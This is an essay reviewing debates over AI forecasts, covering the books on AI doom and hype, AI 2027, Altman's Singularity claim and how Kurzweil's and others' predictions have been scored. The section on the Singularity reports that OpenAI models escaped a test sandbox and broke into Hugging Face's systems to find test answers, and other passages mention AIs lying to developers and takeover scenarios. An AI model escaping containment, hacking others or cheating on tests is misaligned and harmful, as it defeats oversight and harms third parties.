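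Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce AI systems with goals, because training rewards success and a system that pursues goals persistently will succeed at more tasks. But training doesn't let anyone choose those goals, and they think it "vanishingly unlikely" that a superintelligence's goals would match human values. They compare such a system to the chess program Stockfish: predicting its moves would take equal skill, but anyone can predict that it will win. In their view, a superintelligence would take the resources people need, and people would die out. They want every country to halt large-scale work on general AI, though they might exempt narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

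The book reached seventh place on the New York Times bestseller list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcovers in its first weeks, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One reader there asked what this implied, since the book had few Amazon reviews. The lists rank a week's sales without giving totals, and Yudkowsky's long-standing followers could order copies in advance, so the rankings don't show how many buyers were new to the subject.

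The journals that advise booksellers and librarians liked Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kirkus was positive, Booklist gave it a starred review and Publishers Weekly called it an "urgent clarion call". In Britain, Tom Whipple of The Times found the claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Some of the most prominent American reviewers were harsh. Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in the New York Times, and Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that it made no evidence-based scientific case. In The Spectator, Paul Wood called the book important, but another review, *The end is nigh*, criticized its "third-rate sci-fi" and terrible geopolitics. Yudkowsky and Soares want nuclear powers to threaten military strikes on any country that breaks their proposed ban on advanced AI development, and the reviewer thought this could easily start a nuclear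 war that would wipe out humanity before AI could.

Reviewers, including several who rejected the book's conclusion, most often praised it for being readable. Jacob Aron of New Scientist called it "extremely readable" but its argument "fatally flawed". Gary Marcus, in the Times Literary Supplement, found it thoughtful and entertaining but recommended taking it with "an immense amount of salt".

Reviewers most often complained that Yudkowsky and Soares state their premises without defending them, and even some who share their fear made this complaint. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in The Argument, agreed that a superintelligence with its own long-term goals and no particular wish to keep people alive would end humanity, but called for the book's other assumptions to be spelled out and defended. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized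 the book for lacking a detailed account of how modern AI works and why current safety methods would fail. Kraus (2025) reached a similar verdict in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare. This is a serious weakness because few reviewers doubted that people would lose to a hostile superintelligence, and the book needed the most evidence for the more doubtful claim that training would give an AI alien goals.

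Yudkowsky and Soares were blunt on purpose. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes two groups who fear AI. One thinks a moderate tone keeps universities, companies and governments listening. The other, which includes Yudkowsky's institute, thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly. Soares told a writer for the magazine Arc that people in a car heading for a cliff stop the car rather than discuss "gravity risk". The Arc reviewer also noticed that Yudkowsky and Soares play down one of their views in the book, which is meant to unite as many people as possible behind a halt. They believe that enhanced humans might one day build a safe superintelligence, and would want them to.

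In his Guardian review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, David Shariatmadari recalls Yudkowsky's old claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, and adds that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right" (passage reposted in Currier, 2025). He thought anyone who cares about the future should read the book.

In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna warn about the people selling AI. They told El País (*Emily Bender y Alex Hanna*, 2026) that language models only manipulate the form of language. People automatically imagine an author who meant what they are reading, so a machine's output seems to come from a mind. Bender and Hanna also argue that much apparent automation depends on people whom customers never see, such as the remote drivers who help "driverless" taxis (Publishers Weekly, *The AI Con*). They conclude that companies talk up machine intelligence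 to make money and weaken workers, and that there is no reason to expect an AI apocalypse.

Harper published Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* in May 2025, and it came out in Spanish in February 2026 and in Italian by that May. The book's website quotes thirteen publications but no bestseller ranking, so the other book did better on that measure. The extracts are favourable, as expected on a publicity page, and mostly praise the humour and clear writing. Library Journal's reviewer thought the book explained excellently why generative AI "has never been all it's cracked up to be".

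Less friendly reviewers complained that *The AI Con* was one-sided. The reviewer for LLRX, a site for law librarians, credited Bender and Hanna with identifying real problems, such as data centres' energy use and the loss of in-person mentoring, but said they fell short of an objective, well-researched analysis (*Book Review*, 2025). A hostile blogger, benthams, called the book very well written and sometimes funny in *"The AI Con" Con*, but said that reading it was like travelling back to 2020 and that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology. The blogger also noticed that they describe the feared scenario as machines becoming "sentient". Most people who warn about AI say a system could be dangerous without being conscious, so long as it carries out long-term plans.

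The blogger also makes a weaker objection, that Bender and Hanna are inconsistent in saying both that AI produces slop and that it replaces writers. The two claims are compatible because an employer can replace a good worker with a cheap, bad substitute, which is the book's complaint.

Kirkus and the Guardian recommended both Yudkowsky and Soares's book and *The AI Con*, although the two books cannot both be right about where AI is heading. New Scientist rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but its reviewer of *The AI Con* found many of the points about harm to society compelling "regardless of whether you think these systems might be more powerful". Marche's harsh New York Times article covered both books and a third, according to the blog post *A.I. Primers* (Simanaitis, 2025). Critics who praised either book often meant that it was lively and worth arguing with, so a good review is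 poor evidence that the critic believed it.

### *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company racing against China. In one ending, people slow down and keep control, and in the other they keep racing and the AI eventually kills them. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view behind the story into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people at nearly every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades.

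The first claim has the best evidence. Williams cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of software tasks that leading systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019, and every three or four months since 2024. In November 2026 METR also found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This is only the beginning of the feedback loop the scenario depends on. The second and third claims are about what the loop will do later, and nobody has comparable evidence for them.

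The scenario made Kokotajlo well known. He told the New York Times that developers were catching AIs in what looked like blatant lies. The British magazine Prospect counted him among the "AI prophets" and called Narayanan and Kapoor's paper important "if much less hyped".

Its successor, *AI 2040*, appeared in 2026 and drew an attack from George Hotz, an engineer who builds driver-assistance devices and used to believe in runaway AI. Writing as geohot (2026), he argued in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* that intelligence is the bottleneck for only a few things. Making a chip takes three months, he wrote, and people are barely involved, so smarter machines would not make it much faster. He ridiculed a picture of a data centre in the ocean by asking whether anyone had considered the barnacles. He also objected to the scenario's international consortium, which he called "world government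 with sci-fi characteristics" and expected to end in the state taking people's computer chips. He thought much of *AI 2027* had been self-fulfilling, because predicting regulation helped to bring it about.

Hotz makes a good point about chips, but it is about speed. He thinks machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, will probably succeed humanity in the long run.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the general version of his argument in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*. They say that AI methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds. A laboratory may improve a method quickly, but someone then has to turn it into a working product, and organisations have to change how they operate before the product makes much difference. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic and social effects to take decades. In the meantime, they expect people to remain in charge and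 controlling AI to become a growing part of their jobs.

*AI as Normal Technology* bases its policy advice on a forecast that AI will be an ordinary technology. It recommends that governments prepare to withstand accidents and misuse, and that they reduce uncertainty about AI. It warns that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, with ordinary problems such as inequality. The essay calls its forecast a median outcome but attaches no probabilities to it, and it disclaims any knowledge of what comes after the world it describes. The official edition, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is subtitled "An alternative to the vision of AI as a potential superintelligence".

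The essay circulated widely and is becoming a book. One opponent, oliviahelens, suspects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that it is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting this too. That may explain some of its readership, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will spread slowly. Similarly, critics of the industry explain belief in superintelligence by who profits from it, which doesn't show whether the belief is true.

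By November 2026 the two sides were closer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation and presented a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many company heads score high on the first and low on the second. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to slow AI down because they also believe that its capabilities alone will decide what happens. Defenders of the status quo score low on the first and high on the second. The three writers place themselves in the quadrant of people who take both seriously.

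Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics usually reply only that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether trials can be made faster and still be safe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have not abandoned their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which already allowed that a "normal" technology could be transformative. In that essay they called superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent, but they now say they take self-improving AI seriously and want early warning of it.

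The remaining dispute is about whether AI can take over research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers on their own, expert reviewers rejected the papers. METR's findings suggest that AI speeds up research a good deal even while people still direct it. These findings are compatible, and the forecasts differ on how long research will need people.

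Williams sympathises with the sceptics, but warns that their best arguments show only that the advocates are wrong about speed and scale. He thinks none of these arguments is decisive, so even sceptics have to accept that the advocates may be right, and governments should plan for that possibility.

### "In the singularity"

Altman made his Singularity remark on the podcast "Relentless", released on 25 July 2026. He said he had been waiting for this moment all his life and expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive". Four days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, the models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers to the hacking test they were taking. OpenAI had reduced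 the models' safety refusals for the test.

He had made almost the same claim before. In June 2025 he wrote an essay, "The Gentle Singularity", saying that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started, according to The Indian Express's *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. Musk had declared the Singularity in January 2026. Others in the industry were more careful or dismissive. *Am ajuns în era Singularității*, a Romanian report by Știrile ProTV based on Business Insider, includes both Hassabis's "foothills" remark and a comment by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissing such talk as speculation and invention.

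Marcus replied that nobody had said what the word meant. "None of them has actually defined what they mean", he wrote of the company heads, and as far as he knew nobody but him had even asked. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, then tried several definitions in turn:

- *Technical growth beyond human control.* People can still switch these systems off, he wrote. A person at OpenAI started the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and a physical barrier would have stopped it.
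- *Kurzweil's merging of people with AI.* This has plainly not happened.
- *A point past which nobody can see the future.* Marcus doubted that this had come either.
- *Good's machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.* He called the idea that such a machine exists "laughable".

He also cited employers who had boasted that AI let them cut staff but were quietly hiring again. That is evidence that AI has not transformed the economy, but it has little bearing on whether AI has begun to improve itself.

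News coverage supports his complaint about definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the Singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. IBTimes UK added the much stronger claim that AI must first surpass human intelligence. Altman had spoken only of an exponential curve with no tipping point. Kelly's objection to Kurzweil, that no point on such a curve stands out, also applies to Altman. It would be hard to name a year in which Altman's statement was false.

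LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) named a pattern like this "glosslighting" in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. A speaker uses a familiar, impressive word in a narrow technical sense, benefits from the impression it makes, and can fall back on the narrow sense if someone objects. Their examples include "reasoning", "hallucination" and "alignment", and they say glosslighting doesn't require intent to deceive. "Singularity" fits the pattern only partly, because it has no accepted technical meaning to fall back on.

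Marcus does not deny that superintelligence will come, but he thinks it most likely won't arrive this decade, and he worries that people could lose control of it. He considers Hassabis's "foothills" a safer description.

### What critics get wrong, according to their critics

Williams admires some sceptics, but he calls scepticism irresponsible if it dismisses current systems as stochastic parrots or fancy autocomplete, or denies that AI can do things it already does. He also objects to confident predictions that the method behind today's AI is about to "hit a wall", a phrase from the title of a 2022 essay by Marcus.

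Outdated examples are common, and some were already out of date when published. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, described language models in December 2025 as "bad at math". An AI system had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, and in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Donovan's main argument doesn't depend on the example. Donovan, a longtime supporter of fusion energy, has seen easy promises draw money away from hard engineering problems, and adds that nobody knows how to measure a superintelligence.

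Bender responds to such achievements by questioning the category, arguing in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term does not refer to any coherent set of present or near-future technologies. On that view, a proof by one system and a conversation with another are not progress by a single technology towards general intelligence. The blogger benthams objects that something can exist without a definition, since people know things even though philosophers have no agreed definition of knowledge. The objection is right as far as it goes, and vague terms do make it hard to tell when a forecast has failed, but neither point changes what the systems can do.

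ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* gives a stronger version of the sceptical answer. Its columnist accepts that models have performed exceptionally on particular tasks, but asks how much of the credit belongs to the model and how much to the data centres, human evaluators and people who correct its errors.

Critics are also accused of moving the goalposts, or demanding something harder each time a machine passes a test. Marcus is well protected against this charge because in 2026 he judged Altman's claim by the same written list he had used for a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, in early 2025. The list has ten things AI should be able to do, and by Marcus's count current AI could do no more than two. However, he did the scoring himself while being a party to the bet, and he made that count before the Riemann proof.

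Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has let the right lead the discussion. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who expects the left to regard this as a generational mistake. Achiam has an interest in people taking AI seriously, as Bender and Hanna would likely point out.

Critics openly ask who benefits. Bender told El País that she wonders why companies put so much energy into saying that AI will solve everything. The critics' opponents see this as attacking motives instead of making an argument. Asking about motives is reasonable when a company has an incentive to exaggerate and outsiders can't check its claims, but it is less useful when they can, as with a proof that a computer has checked step by step.

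### Are the warnings advertising?

Even before these books, critics said that warnings of doom help to sell AI by implying that it is extraordinarily powerful. The accusation became more common as company heads began to issue such warnings. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), a reading list for people worried by these warnings, describes them as ultimately "the narrative of Big Tech". It quotes *The AI Con*, which calls "doomers" and "boosters" two sides of the same coin because both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that it will be autonomous and powerful.

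Others add that the warnings make the companies issuing them look indispensable. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, wrote that the "prophets" of technology present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. New Humanist magazine noted that several company heads seem to trust their own superintelligence and fear everyone else's. Musk, for example, accused Google DeepMind in 2016 of a philosophy that could lead to an AI dictatorship, and now says his own company can be trusted to build superintelligence. ITWeb's columnist worries that companies promising extraordinary abilities will end up advising governments on how to regulate them.

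Many people who warn about superintelligence, however, have nothing to sell. Becker, in an otherwise scathing review, said that Yudkowsky and Soares are earnest and "not grifters". Their demands would shut down the industry's main business. Williams points out that leading AI scientists outside the companies, and people with impressive forecasting records, also take superintelligence seriously. Bender's question about who gains still applies even if they are sincere, but the industry takes a risk if it encourages a story that leads politicians to demand a halt to AI development.

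Companies' actions on regulation are better evidence of their priorities than their warnings about doom. Altman called superintelligence "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015. But when California tried to regulate the most advanced models in 2024 to prevent catastrophes, OpenAI was among the companies that lobbied against the bill, which failed. That lobbying is a reason to doubt how much Altman's warning guided the company, and it is also evidence against the theory that company heads warn of catastrophe to get regulation that suits them. Anthropic has been more consistent. Amodei told ABC News in June 2026 that the government should be able to block the deployment of unsafe AI.

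An ITWeb columnist compares the AI industry with tobacco and oil companies, which resisted public health measures or contradicted their own climate projections. But those companies played down the harm their products did, whereas critics accuse several heads of AI companies of exaggerating it.

Optimism is also good for business. On the podcast where he announced the Singularity, Altman called the visions of some rival companies "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them. He presented the choice as one between AI authoritarianism and liberty, with OpenAI on the side of liberty. The argument for discounting Amodei's warnings because Anthropic profits from them applies equally to Altman's optimism.

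*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), published in the Indian outlet Newslaundry, accepts that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for supporting a slowdown, but argues that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Anthropic's handling of one model shows how a warning can be both justified and in a company's interest. In April 2026 the company held back its new model, Mythos, saying that people could use it to get past security protections across the internet. The AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Channel 4 that the company's language about Mythos was "purposely vague". By June Anthropic had made an equally powerful model available to some customers. AI systems did find thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software that year, so the danger was real, but the warning had also advertised the model's abilities to potential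 customers.

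## Whose forecasts have held up better?

Whether a forecast is right depends on what happens, not on who profits from it, and enough predictions by futurists and critics have now come due to compare the two groups. But raters have given Ray Kurzweil's predictions scores as far apart as 7% and 94%, so their methods need explaining first.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs a named event, a threshold and a deadline before anyone can score it. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions that have all three, and its writers grade them a year later. They count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among their 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. Their hit rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if each counts as half.

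Forecasts given as probabilities are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The writer Benjamin Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by December 2027. AI solved it in September 2026, so his score is 0.93 squared, or 0.86. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd calls his estimate "woefully off".

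In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Each is a mathematical question with a million-dollar prize. The forecast has a good Brier score, 0.16, but the event happened 14 years before the deadline, and the score doesn't account for how early it was.

### Kurzweil's 86%

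Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 entirely correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He called the other 12 "essentially correct", meaning they were likely to come true within a year or two. The entirely and essentially correct predictions together make up 86% of the total.

One of the predictions Kurzweil marked correct was that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including watches, rings and earrings. On a lenient reading, a phone or a music player is a computer, it is personal because it serves one person, and "commonly" need not mean "usually". In 2009 people carried these devices in their pockets and clipped them to their sleeves, and one market researcher estimated that 500 million processors went into wearable products that year.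 Kurzweil's evidence also included a jacket with 18 concealed pockets for gadgets.

On a strict reading, a phone in a pocket is not embedded in clothing, and hardly anyone in 2009 wore a ring or earring with a computer in it. This reading is closer to what someone would have understood in 1999. IEEE Spectrum points out that handheld organisers and early smartphones dated from the mid-1990s, so if carrying one counts, the prediction had come true before Kurzweil made it.

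He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he graded that prediction essentially correct. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk and expected multicore chips to supply the rest.

The best-known outside assessment is *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. The corresponding figures were 30% and 57% for a second group, recruited through a website where people earned points for good works.

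Kurzweil's allowance for lateness explains little of the gap between his score and Armstrong's. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, he would still score 78%. Much more depends on how people read words such as "common" and "computer". Some raters may also not have known about products already on sale, while Kurzweil tends to think technologies are more widespread than they are.

The number of predictions counted in the book also varied. In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 and called 102 of them (94%) correct or nearly so. By October he counted 147, and Armstrong counted 172. Splitting a passage into separate predictions can raise or lower a forecaster's score. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which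 gave Kurzweil half credit for a failed prediction about roads.

Armstrong told the raters for *Assessing Kurzweil* not to penalise trivial predictions, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true. Other scorers have used stricter scales. When Richard Albright assessed 100 technology forecasts from the 1967 book *The Year 2000*, his eight experts reserved the top grade for "a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized", according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

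Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He thought even 30% accuracy was far better than chance, but when readers asked what accuracy chance would produce, neither he nor anyone else had a convincing way to calculate it.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. He divided them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings. One of the volunteers was Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that this time the raters found 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Armstrong had told them to judge the predictions against the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic. One reader noticed that two of the failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came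 true a few months later because of the pandemic.

The raters unanimously judged five statements false, all of them about virtual touch or lifelike projections of people. Kurzweil did better on software. A reader of Armstrong's first assessment, who had graded some predictions himself, observed that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had arrived almost on schedule, though in 1999 the existing methods gave little reason to expect them. He thought Kurzweil mostly went wrong by expecting hardware and biology to change too fast.

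The lowest score comes from Luu, a software engineer who in 2022 checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and found 7% accurate. An article praising Kurzweil for 86% accuracy had cited the same list.

| Scorer | Predictions | Judges | Right or nearly right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, January 2010, in IEEE Spectrum | 108 for 2009 | Himself | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Himself | 86% |
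| Armstrong, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 9 volunteers | 42% |
| Second group, in Armstrong, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | Website volunteers | 30% |
| Armstrong, 2020, in Slashdot | 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list | Luu | 7% |

Outside estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely, but all are far below his own. The fairest estimate is that about 40% of his ten-year forecasts and about a quarter of his twenty-year forecasts were correct.

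He has repeatedly postponed his forecast about ageing, which is a worse problem than a low score. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining lives every year. By 2016, Luu found, he had moved the date to 2029, and in 2026 he was still putting it about a decade away.

### Other futurists

Luu wanted to know which methods of prediction work and began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Michio Kaku, the physicist and broadcaster, scored 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. The predictions of others, such as Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, were mostly too vague to score. Luu then added, from memory, people who had done well. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%.

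Caplan got his perfect score by betting against other people's rash predictions and making very conservative ones himself. Someone who predicts every year that the world won't end will have a perfect record until it does. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without some measure of how surprising the hits were, and no such measure is generally accepted. Holden Karnofsky, who reviewed the records of science-fiction writers on his blog Cold Takes, says he knows of no clear benchmark separating a fine record from a bad one. He judged those writers' records more kindly than Luu would have, and *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a forum reply, also favors evaluating track records quite differently.

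Luu's low scorers applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth or quantum physics, to every subject and seldom examined their past mistakes. The more accurate predictors knew one field in depth.

### The Turing test bet

Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor avoids most of these difficulties because they agreed on the terms in advance. In *Bet 1*, on the Long Now Foundation's betting site, Kapor predicts that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029. They staked a total of $20,000 in 2002, which will go to the winner's chosen charity.

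*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules, which are much more demanding than a casual chat. Three judges each interview one machine and three people by text message, for two hours per candidate. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. It must also do as well as at least two of the three people when the judges rank the candidates by how human they seem.

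The bet is still open, and forecasters favour Kurzweil. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 forecasters gave him an 85% chance as of October 2025 in response to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Three months earlier, his chance was 60% on a play-money market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* Metaculus forecasters also predicted when an AI would first pass a long test against informed judges who are trying to catch it out. Their median answer was May 2029, only months before the deadline. AI companies train their chatbots to say they are machines, so someone would also have to build or adapt a system to pose as a person for two hours.

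In his 2010 essay, Kurzweil imagined a machine that failed in 2029 and passed in 2033. He wrote that Kapor would win the money but that Kurzweil's own vision would be "essentially correct", because his critics expect the achievement to take centuries or never to happen. He has a point that his view would have been closer than theirs, but anyone can make a forecast look good by comparing it with the most extreme view on the other side.

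### How *AI 2027* is doing

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put many numbers in their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, so that people could check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the pace of each measure with the scenario and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised that to about 75% in July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%.

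| Milestone in *AI 2027* | Due | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | Mid-2025 | The best model scored 74.5% |
| Assistants that order food or book trips appear, but few people use them | Mid-2025 | Correct |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that by October 2025 |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | The lead was two months at most |
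| The leading company earns $38 billion a year | September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
| An AI becomes a formidable hacker | Early 2027 | Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws by April 2026 |

The last row fits a pattern reported by *AI 2027 Tracker*, which is run by an independent observer in Hamburg and follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. It concludes that the dangers are arriving ahead of schedule and most of the raw abilities behind it. In April 2026 it listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead and 10 as on track, or 27 of 53 (51%). Another nine were not yet testable and 13 were only "emerging". Excluding those 22 raises the share to 27 of 31 (87%).

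Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, as Kurzweil did, but gave themselves a mediocre mark. They published each predicted number with its outcome and admitted that a graph they had shared contained an error. The length of coding tasks AI can finish was growing at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but was slightly ahead of the model they had meant to plot.

Other milestones are harder to grade. In *AI 2027*, the stock market rises 30% during 2026, which nobody can judge until the year is over. The job market for junior programmers is "in turmoil", a phrase so vague that a lenient reader could apply it to almost any year.

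The team's dates have moved both earlier and later. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported to business readers that AGI was now likely between 2029 and 2032, apparently treating automated coding and AGI as the same thing. By August, Kokotajlo had moved his date for automated coding to November 2027, while Halstead said January 2029 and Lifland January 2030. These dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. Even under that assumption, Lifland's 80% range runs from June 2027 to October 2070.

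*AI 2027* has been roughly right about the speed of progress so far. It also describes a takeover by machines, or a narrow escape from one, but none of the milestones whose dates have passed tests that part of the scenario or the reasons given for expecting disaster.

### The critics' record

Critics make fewer dated predictions than futurists, because a person can doubt a claim without offering a date of their own. One exception is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks people expect too much of robots and AI too soon. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, some with dates as late as 2050. He began grading them annually in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). Because he grades his own predictions, his scores call for the same caution as Kurzweil's.

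*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the same tools to examine AI's optimists and its skeptics. The optimists were Kurzweil and the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field, and the skeptics were the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. Dreyfus argued correctly in the 1960s that the programs of his day would soon reach their limits. He did not expect machines that follow rules to beat the best human chess players, but they later did.

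Among today's critics, Gary Marcus has made the most claims that can be scored. In March 2022 he claimed that AI's main method was hitting a wall. Read strictly, this was wrong, because ChatGPT appeared eight months later and the length of the tasks that AI could complete kept doubling. On a lenient reading, Marcus meant that building bigger models would not be enough to make them reliable. That has held up better, since larger-scale training on text and other data is only one of four things that Todd says drove progress. The others are training by trial and error, giving models more time to compute an answer, and surrounding them with software that lets them act. But a scorer who accepts the lenient reading should be equally generous about Kurzweil's forecasts.

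In June 2022, Marcus and Wadhwa described a bet Marcus had offered Elon Musk on what AI would be able to do by 2029. Other experts joined in and raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk did not reply. One task was to convert any proof in the mathematical literature from ordinary language into a form a computer can check. AI now does this on a scale few people imagined in 2022. One could still dispute whether it can convert any proof, but Marcus would be unwise to rely on this task to win the bet.

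Marcus was plainly wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a forecast about AI's progress in the subject that Marcus called "pure fantasy", according to Todd. It came true within about 14 months.

Marcus deserves credit for agreeing to be judged. A panel that both sides accept will decide his bet with Miles Brundage about what AI can do by the end of 2027. Under the terms, which Marcus published, AI succeeds at a task if the task is technically feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can therefore count as a success even if no company has attempted it. Kurzweil's scorers never had to decide whether such tasks should count.

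Critics did better than the boldest company heads. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September and found only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad by 2025. The other four were wrong: Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals could stop training radiologists, Musk predicted an AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025, Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code.

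Five forecasts are a small sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest ones. Amodei's forecast was wrong about programmers worldwide but only slightly early about those at his own company. By January 2026, according to Observer, the head of Anthropic's coding product was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code.

### What AI can do in late 2026

On METR's measure, AI could handle software tasks of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, on a harder set with checkable answers, and METR estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

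The same month, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A computer checked every step of the proof. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem of that kind until about 2054, according to Todd.

Most forecasters underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, organisers asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests, to predict AI's scores on standard tests. After 38 questions across all subjects had come due, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts.

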